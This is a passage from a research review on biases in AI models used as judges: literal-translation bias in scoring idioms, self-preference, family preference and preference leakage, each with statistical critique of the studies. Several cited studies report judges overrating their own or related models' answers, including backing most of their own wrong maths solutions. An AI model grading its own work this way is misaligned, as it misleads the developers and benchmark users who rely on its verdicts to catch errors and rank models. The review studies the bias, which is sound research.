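| Qwen-3-32B | 0.898 | 1.180 | 0.719 | 2, with Turkish near 1 |
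| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.707 | 1.737 | 0.577 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.407 | 0.493 | 0.281 | 0 |

Only three of the 21 systems, Gemma-4-31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24, preferred the idiomatic translations in all nine languages. Most of the others had a literality bias in at least some languages, and the older metrics and smaller models had it in most of them.

A ratio of 1 doesn't always mean the judge is fair. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had ratios very close to 1 because it hardly distinguished the translations. In the Arabic, Greek and Spanish tests with reasoning off, it gave every version of a text the same score.

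The size of a ratio also depends on where a judge's scores usually fall. Scores of 40 and 20 give a ratio of 2, while scores of 90 and 70 give a ratio of 1.29, although the two translations differ by 20 points in both cases. The ratios therefore show the direction of a system's bias more reliably than they rank the biased systems.

Larger models within a family mostly did better, which makes sense if recognizing an idiom depends on having memorized it. A judge that hasn't learned the French idiom about hens having teeth may well treat it as a mistranslation of the English one about pigs flying. But OLMo-3-32B did far worse than Gemma-4-31B, which is about the same size. Marmonier and colleagues point to OLMo's much narrower training in languages other than English.

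Training data made a large difference among the conventional metrics too. MetricX-23 XXL and MetricX-24 XXL have the same number of parameters, but in Spanish the ratio fell from 1.206 to 0.496. The newer version's training data included more of the detailed error annotations made by experts, as well as artificial examples of bad translations that the older data rarely contained. The model was also trained to score with or without a reference. We can't tell from the experiment which of these changes mattered most. But since retraining can reverse the bias, it probably isn't inherent in scoring text with a language model.

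Greek, which has the fewest resources of the nine languages, had the highest ratio in 15 of the 21 systems. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' tables, the judge did worst in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. In both cases, errors increase in languages where the judge is less proficient.

Letting the models reason before scoring tended to strengthen the preference they already had. In Spanish, where Qwen-3-8B slightly preferred the idiomatic versions, reasoning moved its ratio from 0.947 to 0.912. In Greek, where the same model strongly preferred the literal versions, the ratio rose from 1.936 to 2.300. Gemma-4-E2B rose from 2.117 to 3.238 in Greek, but in Arabic it switched from slightly preferring the idiomatic versions (0.978) to preferring the literal ones (1.295). One plausible reason is that a model that can't interpret the idiom uses the extra reasoning to compare the translation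 with the source word by word. Gemma-4-31B, which can interpret the idioms, scored literal translations more strictly in every language after reasoning.

#### Mixed translations

In practice, a judge is more likely to see a text with one clumsy idiom than a text made up entirely of them. Marmonier and colleagues therefore joined triplets into three-sentence texts and made four versions of each, with zero, one, two or three literal sentences. A good judge should score the fully idiomatic version highest and give a lower score for each added literal sentence.

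They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Four versions make six pairs, so without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. A judge that gets five pairs right and one wrong scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Scores range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

Gemma-4-31B with reasoning averaged above 0.9 in seven of the nine languages, and its lowest result was 0.715, in Greek. MetricX-24 XXL, which also passed the simpler test, scored only 0.355 in Arabic and 0.387 in French. It can distinguish a text full of literal idioms from one with none, but it is much less reliable on the mixtures in between. CometKiwi averaged −0.796 in Greek, so it ordered most pairs the wrong way round.

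#### How far the idiom results go

These results are better evidence of a bias than the back-translation figures, because many systems had ratios well above the roughly 1 that random guessing would give. But they still don't test translations with the same meaning, since a Spanish reader told that a name "does not touch a bell" would not understand what the source meant. Judges that favour the literal version are misjudging its meaning, probably because its words match the source so closely.

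A few of the triplets are debatable. One French pair sets "aussi vite qu'il le pouvait" ("as fast as he could") against "à toute vitesse" ("at full speed"). The literal version is good French, so preferring it is not an error. Native speakers helped write the translations, but Marmonier and colleagues did not measure how much independent readers agreed with the labels.

The number of idioms is also small. To get longer texts, the experimenters recombined the triplets into 1,200 multi-sentence segments per language, but the Greek segments all draw on the same 15 sentences. A judge that knows three more Greek idioms could therefore look noticeably better. Large and consistent differences, such as the one between Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3-7B, are unlikely to be due to a few idioms, but small differences might be.

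The experiment covered only models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how commercial judges behave. The strongest open model passed in every language, so a newer and larger commercial model would not necessarily have the bias. But many translation companies and researchers use the smaller metrics because they are cheap, either to filter training examples or to pick the highest-scoring of several generated translations. A metric biased toward literal translations would discard "no me suena" and keep the version that mentions a bell.

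### Why closeness to the source can look like quality

The same team has evidence on how such a bias could arise. For *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot needed an automatic measure of how literal a translation is, so they tried several on the idiom triplets. One was LaBSE, a model that turns sentences from different languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. Researchers often use it to check whether a translation preserves the meaning.

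LaBSE rated the literal translation as closer to the English source in about 99% of cases. For example, a Spanish sentence that mentions a bell scores as closer to an English sentence that mentions one. In the three-sentence texts, average similarity fell steadily from 0.870 for fully literal versions to 0.762 for fully idiomatic ones. At least for idioms, this popular measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing works very well as a detector of literal translation.

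Conventional quality metrics start from related multilingual models and are then trained on human ratings. If few of the rated sentences contain idioms, this training does little to weaken the rule that matching words mean matching content, which holds for most sentences. The same rule would also explain why Kunz and colleagues' small models chose idiomatic Swedish more often when the prompt left out the English source, since the literal version then had nothing to match.

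This account partly fits the familiarity view, because a literal translation is often easy to predict from its source. But the judge may be checking for faithfulness and doing it badly, rather than preferring predictable text in general. When a judge grades an ordinary German answer without a source text, it has no English words to match. A bias toward literal translations in translation scoring therefore doesn't show that the same judge would reward stiff, translated-sounding German in an answer to a question.

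### Models as editors of human translations

When a model edits a translation, it has to judge what needs changing. The deliteralization hypothesis, an old idea in translation studies, is that translations become less literal as translators draft and revise them. Marmonier and colleagues tested whether this also holds for language models, using 960 English passages with human translations into 54 languages and regional varieties. The dataset includes the initial translations and versions revised by a human editor.

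Each translation received a score from 0 (free) to 1 (literal), which combined six measures of similarity in meaning, word alignment and grammar. The models translated somewhat more literally than people, though the newest were close. The initial human translations averaged 0.582, compared with about 0.594 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.611 to 0.623 for the Qwen models.

The experimenters then gave the models the initial human translations and asked them to edit where necessary to improve the quality. The prompt did not favor literal or free wording. Human editors, who had changed roughly half of the passages, were slightly more likely to change literal ones, while the models were slightly more likely to change free ones. The correlation between how literal a draft was and whether it was changed was +0.030 for the human editors and between −0.071 and −0.105 for the models.

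The correlations have opposite signs, but they are tiny. How literal a draft was accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the human editors' decisions and at most about 1% in the models'. The models also changed between 87% and 99% of the drafts, so they showed little tolerance for any wording, literal or not, and their correlations depend on the few drafts they left alone.

Like the human editors, however, all the models except OLMo-3-32B made drafts freer more often than they made them more literal. The edited texts still averaged about 0.59 on the index in all three model families, slightly more literal than the initial human translations at 0.582. Perhaps the edits towards literal wording were fewer but larger. The averages also leave out translations that an automatic metric rated as poor, so they may not cover quite the same passages.

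When models revised their own translations, the wording became freer. Marmonier and colleagues asked for two to five successive versions, each meant to improve on the last. With Gemma-4-E4B, the index fell from 0.609 for the first version to 0.535 for the fifth, well below the human average. This is some evidence against the idea that models prefer literal wording, since they moved away from it when asked to improve a text. It is not conclusive, because a model that has to keep producing new versions will run out of close translations, and only a minority of passages reached a fifth version.

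### Creative translations

Idioms are a fairly easy case because a dictionary often lists an equivalent. Literary translators regularly have to invent one, and a judge that compares the result with the source may detect only that it departs from the source. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Gerrits and colleagues (2026) for the concern that model judges may still penalize creative solutions in literary translation.

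Their own experiment uses lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday life. An audience poll supplied the 71 passages. In one, a gentle kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a menacing little rhyme. Without help, language models almost always translated it accurately but in prose, which loses the joke. When given a short explanation of why the line matters, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a version that rhymes "gruff" with "stuff".

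The automatic graders did not distinguish such versions well. Metrics that score a translation without a reference did not track human judgments of the quoted passages, even when Zamaraeva and colleagues gave them only those passages. A model judge given a whole film's translation did no better. The jokes make up a very small part of a film's subtitles, so the judge's verdict probably depended mostly on the thousands of ordinary lines around them.

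A model judge did track the human verdicts when it graded the passages one at a time, checking for specific kinds of error and comparing each translation with a reference approved by a human expert. It could evidently recognize a good free translation when it had a good example to compare with. But the score then depends heavily on the reference, as it did with BLEU. The approved English version of the wolf's couplet does not rhyme, so a judge that follows it too closely could mark down the translation that does.

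## Whether judges favour their own output and their family's

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) raised an early suspicion that judges favour their own answers. According to Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave the same chatbots, and took it as a sign of bias when a model gave itself a higher win rate than people did. But a judge that detects errors people miss would also give an accurate chatbot a higher win rate than people do, even if that chatbot were a different model.

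### Do judges recognize their own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that a model prefers its own text because it can recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in one prompt which was better and in another which the model had written. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each choice.

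Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When judging quality, all three models favoured their own summaries most strongly over human-written ones.

Better writing alone could not explain these preferences. If both judges were unbiased and GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 70% chance of beating GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 would give its own summaries 30% in the same comparisons. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries, although the sum doesn't show which one.

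To test whether recognizing their own output leads models to favour it, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 of the articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. This also happened when they trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, because the experimenters changed one ability and observed the effect on the preference. But the training may have changed other things. Both prompts show two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to pick its own summary in one task may do the same in the other.

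As a control, they trained other models to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer at random, or to always answer "1". These models fell on the same line. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself causes self-preference, but some of the controls are weak. A model that always answers "1" will score 50% on both recognition and preference once the two orders are averaged, whether or not one causes the other.

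Panickssery and colleagues point out a different problem with the length control. If a model recognizes its summaries by their length, length is part of how recognition works, so it can't be treated as a rival explanation. The researchers describe their results as initial evidence. Their experiment shows that recognition and preference can rise together under training, but not that an untrained judge prefers a text because it recognizes it. The experiment also had no independent measure of summary quality.

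### Separating favour from quality

Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 points and a rival's answer 6, while gold judgments put the two answers at 7.5 and 6. The raw gap is 2 points, but the judge's answer really is 1.5 points better, so only half a point is bias:

(8 − 7.5) − (6 − 6) = 0.5

The rival's score matters because some judges give every answer high scores. If this judge had given the rival 6.5, it would have added half a point to both answers and favoured neither.

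In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues take the win rate the judge gives and subtract the win rate the gold judgment gives. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of pairs, while the gold judgment preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, meaning that it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

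Chen and colleagues found much lower DBG scores in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version scored 2.1. Reasoning ability made no consistent difference. Of three models built on the same 32-billion Qwen base, the ordinary one scored 2.6 points, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8, and the reasoning model QwQ scored 0.6. Each score is based on 500 instructions. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of them, the typical sampling error is about two points, so these three scores are hard to tell apart.

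The score of the smallest model is far too large to be chance, but it may not be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues split this kind of measure into two parts:

bias = (share of pairs where the judge's answer is worse × how often it picks that answer anyway) − (share where its answer is better × how often it rejects that answer)

A judge that guesses on every pair, and whose own answers are better in only 8% of them, would get a DBG bias score of 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.42, or 42 points, although it has no preference for its own answers. The smallest Qwen model's score is almost exactly the same. A model that is bad at both writing and judging will get a high DBG score, because by guessing it picks its own answers far more often than they are better.

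#### Who makes the gold judgments

The gold judgments in *Beyond the Surface* also come from language models. Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tested judges from other families. If the panel shares a judge's preferences, it will overrate that judge's answers and hide some of the bias. If the panel penalises the judge's style, the bias will look larger than it is.

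They compared the panel's judgments with people's on 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of pairs, and the panel preferred it in 66%. The panel and the people agreed on 74% of pairs, compared with about 54% expected by chance given those win rates. The panel therefore seems adequate for estimating an overall win rate, at least for these two models, but much less reliable for judging individual pairs.

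This problem doesn't arise in mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

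These two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. For example, a judge might answer 95 of 100 such problems correctly. If it picks its own answer on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself (96%) are justified, even though it backs 80% of its own mistakes. Those few mistakes hardly affect a ranking of models, but they matter more when developers use a judge to catch a model's errors, since a model checking its own work would miss most of them.

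### What remains after controlling for poor grading

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, which replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's, to four earlier experiments. These included the ones in *Beyond the Surface* and the study of news summaries, and the four together covered 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

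The control also reversed the relationship with model size. The table shows Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, in cases where the gold panel rated the judge's own answer as worse.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
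| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was guessing: it chose the inferior answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another's. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes were specific to their own answers. They can still distort a ranking less, because their answers are inferior less often. If a model's answer is inferior in 40% of pairs, an excess of 11.9 points in those pairs raises its overall win rate by about 4.8 points.

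Some of the remaining effects are large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control. For Qwen2.5-72B, 19.3 of 62.0 points remained. On the news summaries, however, GPT-4 accepted inferior summaries from another model more often than its own, by 17.8 points in one collection and 22.8 in the other, which is the opposite of what the recognition hypothesis predicts. These two figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, judged which summaries were inferior.

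The control matches two answers only on both being wrong, or both losing to the same third answer, so one may still be much more convincing than the other. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, which reduces this concern. If the substitute comes from a closely related model, the control also subtracts any preference for the style they share, leaving only the judge's preference for its own text over text that may be very similar.

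In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, reasoning before answering made judges less likely to back their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent reduction once they subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, and self-preference tended to rise in Qwen models. Reasoning probably makes judges better at spotting errors in general, so they back fewer wrong answers, both their own and other models', without necessarily narrowing the gap between the two.

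### Human ratings as the standard

Spiliopoulou and colleagues paid trained annotators to judge answer quality so that their reference ratings would not come from a model. Three people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then judged the answers. Even after the researchers adjusted for the human ratings, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

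The pattern is suspicious because most of the models that seemed to favour themselves were strong and the one that marked itself down was weak. Noisy ratings could produce this pattern. If a model's answers are truly a point better than average, but the annotators' scores are so noisy that the statistical adjustment removes only 0.7 points, the other 0.3 will look like self-preference. For a weak model, the same error runs the other way, so the model will seem to underrate its own answers.

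The human ratings were noisy. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most answers were good and got high marks. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Using human ratings removes the risk that the gold judge shares a model's preferences, but the ratings can still measure quality badly.

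### Comparing judges on the same answer

An experimenter can also hold the answer fixed and change the judge, which removes the need to measure quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The experimenters compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer.

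All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the win rates and differences that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answer | Rank the other judges gave that answer | Difference in places | Difference in score (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
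| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Whether GPT-5.6 Terra appears to favour its own answers depends on the measure. It scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Presumably it scores all answers strictly, but its own slightly less so.

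Claude Opus 5 looks only moderately biased, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it couldn't have raised them by much more than one place. It raised them by nearly that much. A model whose answers rank in the middle has more room to show a bias, so it's risky to rank the judges by these differences.

The small differences also need correcting. When a judge lifts its own answer by one place, the other seven answers drop by a seventh of a place on average. If seven judges each did this, an impartial eighth judge would seem to favour itself by about 0.14 places, because the others had pushed its answer down. That is nearly half of the 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, but only about 5% of the 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

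Every comparison concerns the same answer, so a model can't get a high figure just by writing well. It could get one by being a better judge, if it detected a merit that the others missed and its own answers had that merit. But the eight judges' rankings conflict, so at most one can be right for a given question, and the others err in their own favour. Ansari and colleagues could not yet say which judges come closest to medical opinion, because the physicians in their study had not finished reviewing the answers.

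The effect was smaller in simulated consultations. The same models played a doctor talking to a patient, with a model from another developer as the patient, and then ranked the eight conversations. They ranked their own 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw.

### Does the judge need to know who wrote the text?

Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the medical questions with each answer labelled with the name of its model, and the judges' average bias towards their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If judges favoured text because they knew it was theirs, the labels should have strengthened the bias. The judges evidently didn't need the names, and were probably responding to style, layout or the kind of evidence an answer used.

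Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and styles, and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The judges scored only these selections, not finished stories, and the wording of each sentence was the same whichever model had picked it.

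A simple classifier could still attribute the selections to the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Yet the judges showed no general preference for their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

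That average excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every quality they rated, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. With them included, the average was 0.18. A different model, which kept all ten judges but allowed the degree of bias to vary between them, again showed no significant average preference, though the judges differed widely. A few may favour themselves while others do the reverse. Still, the result suggests that much of the self-preference in other experiments depends on how the text is written, and less of it on the choice of content.

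Chae and colleagues found that all ten judges scored selections higher when a label called them the judge's own. They took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one by another model, and labelled each, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 points and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

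This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where names slightly reduced the bias. One likely reason is that "your own" directly identifies the answer as the judge's, while a judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know that this is its own name. The medical judges could also see all eight answers side by side, with plenty of text to base a preference on. In the older study of news summaries, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences in one news collection but made no clear difference in the other.

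A judge can favour text that is labelled as its own, and it can also favour its own text when no author is named. Hiding the author's name prevents only the first kind of bias.

A judge's preferences also depend on the question it is asked. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reword human passages that contained the answer to a question. When asked to rate quality on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 gave the human passages in one dataset an average of 4.00, its own versions 4.13 and Llama's versions 4.19. It therefore favoured machine wording over human wording, but did not favour its own over Llama's. When the prompt asked instead how well each passage answered the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference. Llama 2 still favoured machine wording, less strongly than before in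 one dataset and more strongly in the other.

### Family preference

A benchmark's organizers can easily prevent a model from grading itself, but they may still use a judge from the same developer. Awuni and colleagues tested whether such judges favour their own family's answers, using a large and a small model from each of four open model families. No judge graded its own text. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts.

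To test for favouritism, Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and measured the share of comparisons that family won under each judge. Checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others can mistake answer quality for bias. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked very biased and the Yi judge looked fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

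| Family that wrote the answers | Share won under its own family's judge | Average share won under the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

The Yi judge gave its own family just under half of the wins, but the other judges gave it even fewer. All four families did better under their own judge than under the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. Part of this gap arises because the other judges favour their own families over the one being judged. If all four judges are equally biased, this accounts for a quarter of the gap, and each judge adds about 5 points for its own family.

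Two people also judged 400 of the pairs without knowing where the answers came from, and agreed on 266. Accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the estimated family preference, so better answers are unlikely to be the main explanation. However, the AI judges matched the agreed human verdict only 57.1% of the time, and they changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which would hide some of any real preference.

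An advantage of 6.7 points could change a ranking, since neighbouring models near the top of one version of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard were typically about one point apart.

Other experiments had similar results. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that, after adjusting for human ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated other models from their families. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, judges were somewhat less likely to mark a response as unacceptable when it came from their own family. That estimate accounts for differences in judges' strictness and in the quality of models' responses. In the medical rankings, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but one of those answers was the judge's own, so the figure combines self-preference with family preference.

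#### Judges of image captions

Models that grade descriptions of images show similar preferences. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models write captions for 4,500 photographs and then score one another's captions, which produced almost 1.3 million scores. They rescaled the scores to remove differences in the judges' generosity and then in the quality of each model's captions, so a positive score means that a judge rated a model's captions higher than the average judge did.

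All twelve models had positive numbers for their own captions, and the highest was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. With twelve judges, this measure can't go much above 3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL's captions as favourably as InternVL did. The number doesn't show how many points InternVL added to its own captions, because the rescaling makes small and large disagreements the same size.

Koyama and colleagues also found that models in certain families favour one another's output. LLaVA-1.5, for example, preferred captions by other LLaVA models. They suggest this may be because the models share training data and a connector, the component that passes information from the image to the language model. If so, a model's family depends on the parts and data it shares with other models, and its developer's name is only a rough guide.

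#### Preference leakage

Training data can also create a relationship between models from different developers. A company may train a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, then measure its progress with GPT-4o as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Leakage* that the small model picks up its teacher's style and that the teacher, as judge, rewards it for that style. The problem also arises when the judge and the teacher belong to the same model family, or when one was developed from the other.

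In one study, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Copies of the same smaller model differed only in which large model's answers they were trained on. The three large models then compared pairs of these copies by their answers on two benchmarks.

Li and colleagues measure leakage as the percentage by which a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. They then average this percentage over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, its average is 50%, and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

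Leakage scores were high when Gemini was one of the two teachers. The pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students, and the pairing of Llama and Gemini averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but one biased judge could have produced this pattern. Suppose two students are equally good, GPT-4o judges them fairly, and Gemini gives its own student 70% of the wins. GPT-4o's student then wins 50% under GPT-4o and 30% under Gemini, so its result under its own teacher is 25% above its average. Gemini's student wins 70% under Gemini and 50% under GPT-4o, which puts it about 17% above its average. The leakage score is the mean of these two figures, 21%, even though GPT-4o is unbiased. The score measures how far two judges disagree in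 favour of their own students, but doesn't show which judge is biased. GPT-4o and Llama may also have such similar preferences that each favours the other's student as much as its own.

The link to training data is better supported. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with text from people or other models, leakage increased with the teacher's share of the mixture. The smallest students tended to show the most leakage, perhaps because they learned the teacher's formatting and phrasing more readily than its knowledge.

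The judges had difficulty recognizing the output of models trained on their own text, so this kind of favouritism doesn't seem to depend on recognition. It is also hard for outsiders to detect, because most developers don't publish their training data. An organizer who picks a judge from a different company may still pick one whose output was used to train the model being evaluated.

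## Whether predictability explains the preference

The familiarity view treats self-preference and a taste for translationese as two cases of one bias towards text with low perplexity.

Predictability explains the preference only if the favoured text is more predictable to the judge than its rival and gets a higher score for that reason. Most of the experiments test only one of these conditions.

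### Perplexity and self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference in eight models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They adapted a fairness standard called equal opportunity, under which a classifier should identify deserving cases equally often in every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

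bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Its bias, measured as the difference between these two rates, is 0.520.

A judge that is always right could get nearly the same figure if the voters make mistakes. Suppose a model's answers are better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will prefer the model's answer in 820 pairs (810 correctly, 10 by mistake) and the other answer in 180 pairs (90 correctly, 90 by mistake). The judge will agree with them in 810 of the 820 pairs, or 98.8%, but in only 90 of the 180, or 50%. Its measured bias is 0.488, even though it doesn't favour either side. For a weak model, the same calculation gives a negative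 bias, and three of the weaker models in the experiment had negative scores. So some of GPT-4's 0.520 may be favouritism, but we can't tell how much from this measure.

The perplexity test is more informative, and covers the six models for which perplexity was available. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity given the user's question, then grouped pairs with similar differences. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. Four of the six judges (two Vicuna models, Koala and an Open Assistant model) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did the same when they judged these answers.

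Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six judges, the two sets gave similar results at the same difference in perplexity. This is the best evidence that predictability accounts for self-preference, because a judge that favoured its own text for some other reason should have chosen it more often than equally predictable text by others. All six models also had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models' answers.

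The link between perplexity and judges' preferences is still a correlation, and other features, such as length, could produce it. The later words of a long answer are easier to predict from the earlier ones, so long answers tend to have lower perplexity per token. A judge that favors long answers more than people do would therefore also seem to favor predictable ones. Human votes are also noisier than a judge's verdicts, which can make the judge look more sensitive to perplexity even if its average preferences match the voters'.

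### Closeness to English

For translationese, Zhang and colleagues proposed two measures of what might attract a judge. The first is closeness to English inside the model. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues compare that list with the average list for English text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They then average over the L layers:

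closeness(x) = (1/L) × Σ cos(h_l(x), c_l)

where h_l(x) is the representation of text x at layer l, and c_l is the English average at that layer. For a human text H and its back-translation M, they take the difference, closeness(H) − closeness(M). A negative value means that the machine text is closer to English.

The second measure is surprisal given an English version of the content:

surprisal(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log P(x_t | English version, earlier tokens of x)

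where T is the number of tokens in the text. They divide the machine text's surprisal by the human text's. If the machine text averages 2.0 per token and the human text 2.5, the ratio is 0.8, and anything below 1 means that the machine text is easier to predict from the English.

Both measures correlated with the verdicts as the familiarity view predicts. The machine text won more often when it was closer to English than the human text was, and the surprisal ratio was lower in pairs the machine text won than in pairs it lost. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges mistake these properties for quality.

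An unbiased judge could produce at least the second result. Back-translation leaves some texts nearly intact and garbles others. A garbled sentence is harder to predict from an English version of the content, and a competent judge will reject it. The machine text will then have higher surprisal in the pairs it loses because it is worse in those pairs. To rule this out, the experimenters would need human ratings of each back-translation, so that they could compare pairs whose machine texts are equally good but differ in predictability.

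### Swedish sentences with and without the English source

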